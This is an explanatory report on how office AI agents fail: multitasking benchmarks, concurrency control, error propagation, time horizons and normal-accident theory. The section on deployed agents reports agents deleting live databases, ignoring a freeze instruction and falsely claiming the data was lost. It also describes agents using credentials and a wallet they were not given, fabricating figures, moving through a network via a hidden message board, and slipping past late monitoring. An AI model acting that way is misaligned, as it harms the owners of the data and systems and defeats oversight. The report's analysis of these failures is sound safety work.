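Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called AOS-Bench, in which an agent receives computing tasks over time and has to manage them on one machine with four processors and 8 GB of memory. A medium workload has 10 tasks arriving over 20 minutes, and a heavy one has 20 arriving over an hour. As a baseline, the same agent also does each task alone.

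All five systems scored 13.0 to 22.7 points lower on heavy workloads than on the same tasks in isolation. On medium workloads, the losses ranged from 1.8 points for Claude Opus 5 to 25.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The isolated scores would have given a buyer no reason to prefer either GLM-5.3 (74.9%) or Kimi-K3 (74.3%), but when the tasks arrived as a stream, GLM-5.3 scored 53.9% and Kimi-K3 scored 68.1%.

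Most of the loss on heavy workloads came from tasks the agent never took on, didn't finish in time, or finished only after exceeding the memory limit. Tasks it completed normally accounted for at most 1.3 points of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on one task at a time and never took on 48% of the tasks in the heavy workloads. Neglected tasks are hard to oversee because they leave no visible error, such as a bad payment or a broken page.

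Performance could also vary between runs. Given the same 30 tasks three times, Kimi-K3 completed 30, then 6, then 30. A simple rule worked about as well as letting the agent manage its own tasks. When Zhu and colleagues had GLM-5.3 work on exactly two tasks at a time, it came within four points of the best policy they tried.

All five systems completed more work successfully per minute when handling the stream than when doing the tasks in sequence, and on medium workloads they were 1.5 to 2.2 times as productive, so these results don't mean that agents should work on one task at a time. The isolated runs had more time and computing power in total, so part of the loss comes simply from sharing a machine. The tasks in AOS-Bench had no deadlines or priorities and didn't depend on one another, so the benchmark leaves out much of what makes a busy office hard to manage.

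*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle results that arrive late or out of order. In its 200 tasks, split evenly across eight scenarios, a main agent hands parts of the job to subagents and keeps working while they run. A controller then delivers a result at an awkward moment. In one task, the agent has already negotiated a purchase and saved the agreed price of $42 when an older offer arrives, and it has to leave the agreement unchanged.

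Each response gets a process score P and an outcome score Q, both between 0 and 1. P is the average of up to four parts: making the necessary changes, preserving valid work, avoiding forbidden changes and repeating the necessary checks. Q measures whether the final result meets the requirements. The overall score is 100 × (P + Q) / 2. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added some late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. The part about forbidden changes didn't apply to this task, so P was (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the overall score was 83.3.

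Averages were much lower, from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. A program written to give the right response scored above 96, so the standard is achievable. Agents did worst with duplicate reports, averaging 8.6, and with subagents that failed, averaging 12.2. In an office, an agent that treats a repeated message as new may make the same payment twice. Some of the zeros come from agents that finished the job before the late result arrived, so the scores partly reflect a failure to wait.

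All nine agents completed fewer tasks when the main agent got results one by one (26.0% on average) than when it got them all together at the end (29.7%). The gap is small, and the subagents were rerun each time, so some of it may be chance. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result raised their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

### Borrowing from databases

Banks and airlines have let many people change the same records at once for decades, using techniques called concurrency control. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures people blame on poor communication between agents are lost updates and stale reads, and that developers should prevent them with the same techniques. They write about several agents that share files or data, but their argument also applies to one office agent that runs its tasks in parallel.

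The usual goal is serialisability, which means that the result is the same as if the tasks had run one after another in some order. The customer's record fails this test because running the tasks one after another, in either order, would have left it with both the new address and the $5,000 limit.

Databases have two classic ways to achieve it. Under locking, the credit task can't use the record until the address task has finished with it. Under optimistic control, both tasks go ahead, but before saving a task's changes, the system checks whether anything that task read has since changed. If so, the task starts again.

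Locking records and restarting tasks both have serious drawbacks for agents. A database holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while the model reasons. Restarting is just as bad because it wastes minutes of paid computation. Agents also tend to read far more than they need, so they lock more records and run into more conflicts.

Lyu and colleagues measured these effects on ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from server administration. They also tested their own method, which notifies an agent when something it has read changes and lets it repair only the affected part of its work.

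| Method | Time in the server example | Trial copy | Average speed over ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | 1.00 |
| No control | 31.8 s | Faulty | About 1.5 |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Correct | 1.04 |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | Correct | 0.93 |
| Notify and repair | 32.8 s | Correct | 1.4 |

Without any control, only 13% of runs ended correctly. Locking and optimistic control fixed most of the errors but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel, and optimistic control also used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes and customers pay for). Locking was slow because each agent often held something the other needed, so one had to undo its work and start over. Lyu and colleagues designed every pair of tasks to conflict, so the delays and extra token use would be smaller in an office where most tasks are unrelated.

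Better models may not resolve these conflicts by themselves. In the server example, each step was correct when the agent took it, and a more capable model with the same information would probably have done the same. Capability helps once the software tells the agent what has changed, because the agent must then judge whether the change matters. Notify and repair relies on that judgment and failed in 5 of 100 runs because the agent judged wrongly.

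Payments and external mail are harder to handle because nobody can reliably take them back. Lyu and colleagues built a system that holds such actions until every task ahead of them in a fixed order has finished. This would delay two of the office agent's most useful functions.

The software also has to track what each task has read, and *S-Bus* could observe only 26.1% of reads in one workload. Then it has to determine which changes matter. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes checking whether anything has changed from checking whether a particular condition still holds. If a colleague corrected a supplier's phone number before a payment, the first kind of check would stop the agent, while the second could look only at the bank details and the amount owed, and let the payment proceed.

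Vendors currently recommend the simpler approach of keeping tasks apart. OpenAI advises users of Codex, its coding agent, not to let two running threads modify the same files. Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* explains how to give each coding session its own copy of the files. Separate copies seem to help with code. Yang and colleagues cite a system that scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% without them, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. But a company can't give each task its own copy of the bank account. Giving each task different things to change isn't enough either, since the problem in the server example arose even though the two agents never wrote to the same object.

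Concurrency control would have preserved the customer's new address but done little for the team whose meeting Qwen3.8-Max cancelled, because the agent had up-to-date information about the room and permission to change the booking. Preventing that cancellation requires a booking system that records who owns each meeting and stops the agent from cancelling it without asking the owner.

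## How does a failure in one function spread to others?

Suppose nobody notices that the agent's second save replaced the customer's new address with the old one. At first the mistake exists only in the customer record. A month later, that one wrong field has caused errors in three functions: the company has sent a spare part to an empty building, paid the courier and booked an engineer to visit the same building.

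Failure propagation is the spread of an error from one step, function or task to others. The case here is invented, but it uses only ordinary features of office agents. The address can pass from one function to another as output that becomes input, or through shared memory, shared credentials or a shared plan.

### Four routes for one wrong address

Most errors probably spread because one function uses what another has produced. When the customer orders a spare part, the purchasing function copies the incorrect address in the customer record onto the order. The payment function later finds the same address on the order and the courier's invoice, and pays. A supervisor who approves the order sees an address that matches the record, and one who approves the payment sees an invoice that matches the order. People usually find this agreement reassuring, but here all three documents contain the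 same mistake. The only evidence of it is the customer's original email, which a payment approval screen is unlikely to show.

The error can persist in shared memory after somebody has corrected the record. An employee corrects the customer record on Tuesday, but one of the agent's saved notes still gives the old address for morning deliveries, and on Thursday the agent uses its notes to arrange another delivery. A supervisor who checks the record will find nothing wrong. The supervisor can find the cause only if the harness lets people read the notes, and can find it quickly only if each note has a date and a source. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) cites reviews of large deployments that identify feedback through common memory and tools as one reason tests of a single agent predict so little about a group. The functions of one broad agent often share even more of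 their memory than separate agents do.

Shared credentials let the agent change the address in more places. Suppose that all eight functions log in through one account, and that the customer has also entered the new address in the billing system. While answering an email, the agent notices that billing and the customer record disagree, and it changes billing to match the record, overwriting the company's other correct copy of the address. Answering email doesn't require permission to edit billing data, but the account has that permission because the payment function needs it. A supervisor reading the billing log would see a successful change by an authorised account, under the same name as every other change the agent makes. If the email function had its own account, without permission to edit billing data, the attempt would have failed and left a permission error for somebody to investigate.

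A shared plan can pass the mistake on to customers whose own records are correct. When the agent is asked to organise next month's engineer visits, it groups this customer with two others who live near the old address. It reserves the engineer's day, orders parts and writes to all three. Correcting the address afterwards doesn't rearrange the visits. The plan looks sensible to the supervisor because each step follows from the one before, and the error is in an assumption the agent made before the first step. That assumption may appear only in the model's early reasoning, which the harness may not have saved.

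### Finding the step at fault

When the customer complains about the missing part, somebody has to trace the problem back to the lost update. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models can trace failures in this way. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The researchers then asked a language model to identify both by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it to narrow the search.

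The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent that failed but only 14.2% for identifying the faulty step, and some methods did worse than guessing. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do much better. The gap matters because a supervisor who knows only which agent failed can stop trusting it but can't fully repair the damage. That requires finding the faulty step, since everything that depends on it may be wrong too.

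An error is far easier to locate when every step has a known right answer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next, so a script could find the first wrong value by comparing the agent's list with the correct one. Parts of office work can be checked in a similar way. A program can check that an invoice adds up, but it needs a trustworthy source to check an address.

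The address error is also harder to trace than most of the failures in these studies, because the harm and its cause are in different trajectories. In the purchasing trajectory, the agent copied the address accurately, so a search for the faulty step would find nothing. The two trajectories that updated the customer record also look sound when read separately. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that some accidents have no single root cause and arise from a combination of factors. An investigator would have to compare the two record-updating trajectories by time, and would need a log showing which task last wrote each field.

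Telukunta and colleagues sorted documented failures of deployed agents by level: the individual agent, groups of agents, the people supervising them, and the operation of the whole fleet. They report that 82% of the failures involved more than one level. This suggests that failures often spread beyond the level where they begin, but the figure covers levels, not functions, so it doesn't measure how often an error passes from, say, mail to payments. It also relies on public accounts, and people are presumably more likely to write about a failure that spread.

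### Many steps, each slightly unreliable

A long chain of steps is fragile even when the functions don't interact. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

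An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time therefore fails on most 100-step tasks. Work that crosses several functions tends to take more steps than work within one, which makes failure more likely. But the formula depends on assumptions that often don't hold for real agents, and most of these assumptions make the predicted success rate too low.

Agents often notice and repair their mistakes. Multiplying the success rates of each step ignores this, because it assumes that one error ruins the task. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent fixes a share c of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With p at 99% and c at 90%, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same improvement as if the agent made a tenth as many errors.

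There is some evidence that agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. However, they also noticed that agents struggled in settings without clear feedback. The wrong address is an example, because the order goes through, the payment clears, and no error message gives the agent a reason to look again.

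The formula also treats every step as essential. If only 20 of the 100 steps affect the result, an agent with a 99% success rate per step gets all 20 right 82% of the time. For the office agent, the formula counts a clumsy sentence in an internal note the same as a wrong digit in a bank account number, although only the wrong digit does harm.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose that one in ten 100-step tasks starts from a false premise that spoils ten of its steps, and that nothing else goes wrong. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 90% of tasks contain no errors, compared with 37% under the formula. The wrong address produces this pattern because it causes a series of mistakes for one customer while most customers have no trouble.

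When errors cluster, more tasks are free of them, but checking becomes less effective. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has agents attempt the same task several times. Zhao cites another analysis of METR's data in which the attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. A company that checks a model's work by asking the same model to redo the job should therefore expect it to repeat many of its mistakes.

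Zhao's own experiments show an error in the opposite direction. The formula uses the same p however long the task is, which makes it too optimistic. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 arithmetic problems in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with 48, and ran each version eight times. The first 24 steps were identical. The model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long version. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and problems of 48 and 96 steps, success on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer version.

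The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao set the second half as a separate problem and supplied the correct halfway value, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short problem. Splitting jobs this way would be useful in office work too, provided that somebody has verified the halfway value. Both models are small and the problems involved no tools, so the size of the drop doesn't apply to an office agent. Still, a vendor's 99% success rate on short jobs may not hold for the same steps inside a long one.

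### What time horizons add

METR's data on task length offer a way to test the compounding idea on agents that do use tools. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an agent attempt it several times, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone, because, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

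Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a simple rule fitted the early data: an agent seemed to have a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the compounding formula again, with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life like that of a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is S(t) = 2^(−t/T). An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work then has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

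Solving for t gives a horizon of T × ln(q)/ln(0.5) at any other success rate q. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is 13 hours, its 99% horizon is 35 minutes and its 99.9% horizon is three and a half minutes.

The rule was a little too generous even in 2025. Under it, 80% horizons should be three times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues measured them as four to six times shorter. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis fitted a curve with one more parameter, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k). Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. The fitted k was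 about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans.

With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon of the 40-hour agent falls from 35 minutes to about two minutes. But METR's usual curve fits the data slightly better than the new curve and predicts 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, which is a problem because much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

Even the falling failure rate may be an artefact of averaging. For example, the rate could be constant within each task, but half of all tasks could be hard and have a half-life of one hour, while the other half are easy and have a half-life of ten hours. Then 28% of all tasks would fail in the first hour, 22% of the rest in the second and 16% of the remainder in the third, because the hard tasks drop out early. Zhao proves that success curves like METR's can't show whether the rate within each task is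 constant, falling or even rising.

A supervisor who has time for only one check gains more from an early check if the failure rate falls during a task, and from a late one if it rises. Zhao examined METR's repeated attempts and found no sign of a falling rate, and some signs of a rising one in several leading models. But this holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, which wasn't the case in the arithmetic experiment.

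METR published its newest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits both figures to the news outlet The Information. In the 2025 data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest 50% horizon, at 59 minutes.

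The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) suggested that the best models' 50% horizons might need to be cut by about 30% because of uncertainty about human completion times, but it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that reworking the human times in several ways never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

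Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These numbers need even more care when applied to office work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

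A day of office work consists mostly of short jobs rather than one long task. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The office agent's failure rate on short tasks therefore matters most, and estimates of it disagree by a factor of 20. METR can't easily resolve this disagreement. In January, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. However, the office agent's jobs aren't fully separate, since they share records, memory and an account.

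### Accidents without a broken part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems, several small faults can combine to cause a disaster even though none is serious alone. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see or understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because the water behind it behaves predictably. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a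 problem in one department can wait a few days. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow expected them to have serious accidents however hard people tried to prevent them.

He also thought the two properties require contradictory kinds of management. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate and improvise, whereas operators of a tightly coupled one need to follow strict procedures immediately. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact with the rest.

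A broad agent has high interactive complexity because its functions share a model and often a context. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as one component only hides its vast number of parts and inputs. A scheduling agent with access to one calendar has much lower interactive complexity, closer to that of the dam.

How tightly the agent's functions are coupled depends more on its deployer. If the agent can read an invoice, pay it and tell the supplier within a minute, the functions are tightly coupled. If payments wait until five o'clock and outgoing orders stay in a queue for an hour, the same functions are more loosely coupled, and an employee who spots the wrong address at noon can still stop the parcel. Perrow's theory therefore gives a reason to add delays even where nobody approves each action, although a delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the problem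 in time.

The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it's hard to test. He offered no precise scale for complexity or coupling, so a critic can always suspect that a system was rated high on them because it had an accident. A long safe record doesn't refute the theory either, because its defenders can reply that the accident hasn't happened yet.

Some complex organisations seem to run safely for decades. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers in the 1980s, attributed their good records to constant training, backup staff, open reporting of mistakes and letting whoever knows most take charge in a crisis. Scott Sagan compared this view with Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses despite an apparently excellent record, and judged that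 Perrow's theory explained them better.

Kroll and colleagues argue that before disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl, somebody usually knew about the hazard and the organisation didn't act, so people are wrong to blame these disasters on unforeseeable interactions. Before Challenger, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the space shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold. If the same is true of agents, a company might prevent more harm by acting on the complaints it already has than by trying to imagine every strange combination of functions.

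With the office agent, an employee in dispatch who has seen two parcels come back needs a way to report it, and the queue needs to hold work long enough for the report to make a difference. I don't think a deployer has to choose between theories to provide both.

### When does a failure stay local?

Perrow's axes don't measure how far a failure spreads. Percolation theory, the mathematics of how connected the parts of a network are, suggests that nearly every failure stays small until the connections pass a threshold, after which a single failure can reach much of the system.

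As a simplified example, suppose the customer's address is recorded wrongly, and each wrong record, note or plan corrupts R further ones on average. The original error produces R others, these produce R² more, and so on, so the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1. Counting the original, the error appears in two places on average when R is 0.5 and in ten when R is 0.9.

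Once R exceeds 1, the sum has no limit and only the size of the network stops the growth. Some errors still die out by chance. In a large network with random connections, an error that doesn't die out eventually reaches a share S of the network, where S = 1 − e^(−RS). That share is about 58% when R is 1.5 and about 80% when R is 2.

R is the number of places that reuse a record multiplied by the chance that an error gets through each time. If five places reuse each record and checks stop 70% of errors, R is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1. If the checks stop 85%, R falls to 0.75 and the average error reaches four places in all. Near the threshold, a modest improvement in checking can greatly reduce how far errors spread. Adding a function that reads the same records raises R.

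The eight functions are too few for a sharp threshold, so the argument applies to the thousands of records and notes they share. The connections through these records aren't random, because many tasks reuse a customer record but almost none reuse the minutes of an old meeting. Heavily used records generally make it easier for errors to spread.

There is little evidence on this point for agents. Telukunta and colleagues mention percolation theory as a way to relate connections to how far a cascade spreads, but their own studies examine failure reports, governance tools and the maturity of company deployments. They also cite experiments in which populations of 24 to 200 language-model agents developed shared conventions and biases that no individual agent had. These show that behaviour can spread through a group of agents, but not that there is a threshold number of connections. In *Systemic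 Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use invented scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare, and describe research on such risks as only beginning.

A company could roughly estimate R for its own agent by creating a few fictitious customers with wrong addresses, letting the agent work for a week in a test copy of the office systems, and counting how many new places each wrong entry reached directly.

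## What have failures of deployed agents shown?

A test copy of a company's office systems protects the company only if the agent can't reach the live systems from the copy. PocketOS is a small firm that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent working in its test environment took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

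### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to April 24, which fits the founder's description of a Friday afternoon, though much of the press gives April 25.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that founder, Jer Crane, describes a routine task that ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a login didn't match what the system expected. The agent chose to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and the deletion didn't require approval. The trouble began with the agent's autonomy, since an agent that had to stop and ask would have left the task unfinished and asked what to do. Crane notes that Cursor advertises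 guardrails against this kind of action. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Tom's Hardware reported on the aftermath in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, so it isn't clear why the guardrails didn't prevent the deletion.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, which works like a password for software. It searched for one on its own initiative and found it in a file unrelated to the task, where somebody had left it readable to the agent. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a programmers' critique of the case, objects to this sort of ordinary carelessness. Leaving the token there also meant that the agent's real permissions included those of any token it could find, beyond the ones PocketOS had meant to give it.

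Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete live data. The token's broad permissions caused the damage, although the two companies disagree about who was responsible. Crane says that Railway's tokens can't be limited and that nothing warned him. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes cover a single workspace or project. They seem to limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

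The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Railway's API, through which programs send Railway instructions, carried out the request immediately. A person deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway had configured the API badly and has since added the same delay to it. In Perrow's terms, the delay loosens the coupling. It would have let Crane undo this deletion, because Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

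Railway's *Backups* page lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but Crane found that Railway stored these backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. An error in a coding task had spread to scheduling and payments, much as the wrong address did.

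Railway turned out to have a separate set of backups at another site. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane confirmed the recovery that Sunday. His original post, which has more than 6.8 million views, still describes three months of lost reservations.

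PocketOS would have kept its live data if the agent had asked first, if the token had been inaccessible or had fewer permissions, or if Railway's API had waited before deleting the data. Abdelwahab argues that a person would have been less likely to make this mistake, because people know that test and live systems differ even when the API treats them the same. That is plausible, but an engineer who sent the same request by accident would have lost the data just as fast.

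Cursor is a coding agent, so its range of functions is fairly narrow, but its permissions reached much further than anyone at PocketOS realised. The number of functions had little to do with the failure. A supervisor who had carefully listed everything the agent could do would still have left out deleting the live database, because Crane believed the token only managed domains.

Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A model asked to explain a past action writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context, so the trajectory is better evidence of what happened. Still, the confession quotes a rule that forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a volume through Railway's API. Crane concludes that written instructions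 are only advisory and that the tools themselves have to enforce the limits, which seems right whether or not the rule applied.

### Replit, Meta and a photographer's files

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from written requests, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the service. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent also told him he couldn't get the data back, but he restored it anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

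Replit's agent already had access to the live database, so it didn't have to look for a token. This made the configuration fault simpler than the one at PocketOS. Replit's agent also ignored a more direct instruction. Both owners at first overestimated the loss, Lemkin because he relied on the agent's false statement and Crane because the backups appeared to be gone in Railway's interface.

Narrower permissions for the agent would have helped in either case, but they wouldn't have prevented an incident at Meta. An engineer there posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an AI agent answered it. TechRadar's *AI agents create new risks requiring continuous monitoring and oversight* reports that when the engineer followed the advice, large amounts of sensitive user data became visible to engineers who weren't authorised to see it. The agent only gave advice and the engineer made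 the change, so a person could have stopped the mistake, as in an approval step, but didn't catch it.

*AI agents behaving badly*, published by the accountancy body ICAEW, describes a consumer case in which a photographer in Greece wanted an agent to sort through his files, and it deleted everything instead. He accepted part of the blame for trusting it so much. Even an agent with a single function, such as sorting files, can do serious damage if it can delete them.

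### The cases OpenAI has published

OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by October 16, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the earliest was in January and the latest on October 6, with most in May or June. Many happened during training or testing, so they are closer to laboratory accidents than to the PocketOS incident. But the agents were sometimes connected to other people's real systems.

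In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI hasn't named the website. The agent repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether its actions were ethical, but went ahead anyway. The AI model grading its work didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. In the other critical case, an agent that was looking up public data accessed internal systems and changed them.

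On June 26, an agent under test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. It reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the money "effectively abandoned". An earlier report, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), describes an agent looking for earnings figures for a California county. It used exposed credentials without authorisation, and when it still didn't find the figures, it made them up. As at PocketOS, these agents found a way to get access and treated that as permission to use it.

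OpenAI often learned of the incidents late. The four it added in October all took place in June, and it didn't know about three of them until August or September. For example, it discovered the cryptocurrency payment in September.

In the best-known case, which OpenAI disclosed in July, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. OpenAI staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. An internal team had noticed an agent using the message board a month earlier, and had also seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. This fits Kroll and colleagues' argument that somebody usually knows about the hazard before a disaster.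 A rule about who has to act on an alert would have helped more here than better monitoring.

Britain's AI Security Institute responded faster than OpenAI when agents it was testing did something unauthorised online. It had deliberately switched off some of the models' safeguards and given them internet access, and it hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that after detecting the activity, the institute ended the tests, isolated the affected systems and disabled all access to the models by the end of the day. However, this response time is measured from detection, and several of OpenAI's longest delays came before detection.

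The 19 cases OpenAI has published are probably an undercount. The framework for publishing them is voluntary, so the company can choose to leave some out. OpenAI also says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations, which implies that some runs previously went unmonitored. A company that has published no incidents may have looked less carefully.

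### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover many more companies than case reports do, but in much less detail. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) takes its figure from the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, commissioned the work and announced the results in *New Cequence & EMA Research*. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) describes a Harris Poll for Dataiku, an AI software company.

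A month later, Kelly (2026) reported a much higher British figure from another business software company, ServiceNow, in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has also published a survey on agents that exceed their permissions.

| Survey for | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cequence | 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
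| Dataiku | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent broke company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers | 31% overall, 53% in the UK |
| ServiceNow | Cybersecurity leaders, with results for UK firms | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% in the UK |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Organisations | Agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |

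The results depend heavily on what counts as an incident. TechInformed breaks EMA's 65% into 29% who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and 36% who caught a near miss before it did material harm. The 29% is close to Dataiku's overall figure of 31%, which also counts only breaches with consequences. The two surveys asked different people, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but "about three in ten report some actual harm" is a fairer summary than either headline. The severity of that harm is largely unclear, because EMA's results don't separate the types of harm, which range from exposed data to damaged reputation.

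The phrase "gone rogue" in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) suggests something worse than a breach of company policy, but an agent that gives a customer too large a discount would count. The British sample may also be small, since an earlier round of Dataiku's survey included only 75 UK respondents out of 600, according to IT Brief New Zealand. If the later round had about as many, sampling error alone would give the UK figure of 53% a range of about 42% to 64%. Even the low end is above the overall figure of 31%, but the gap doesn't show that British firms run their agents badly. They may watch them more closely or be more willing to admit problems.

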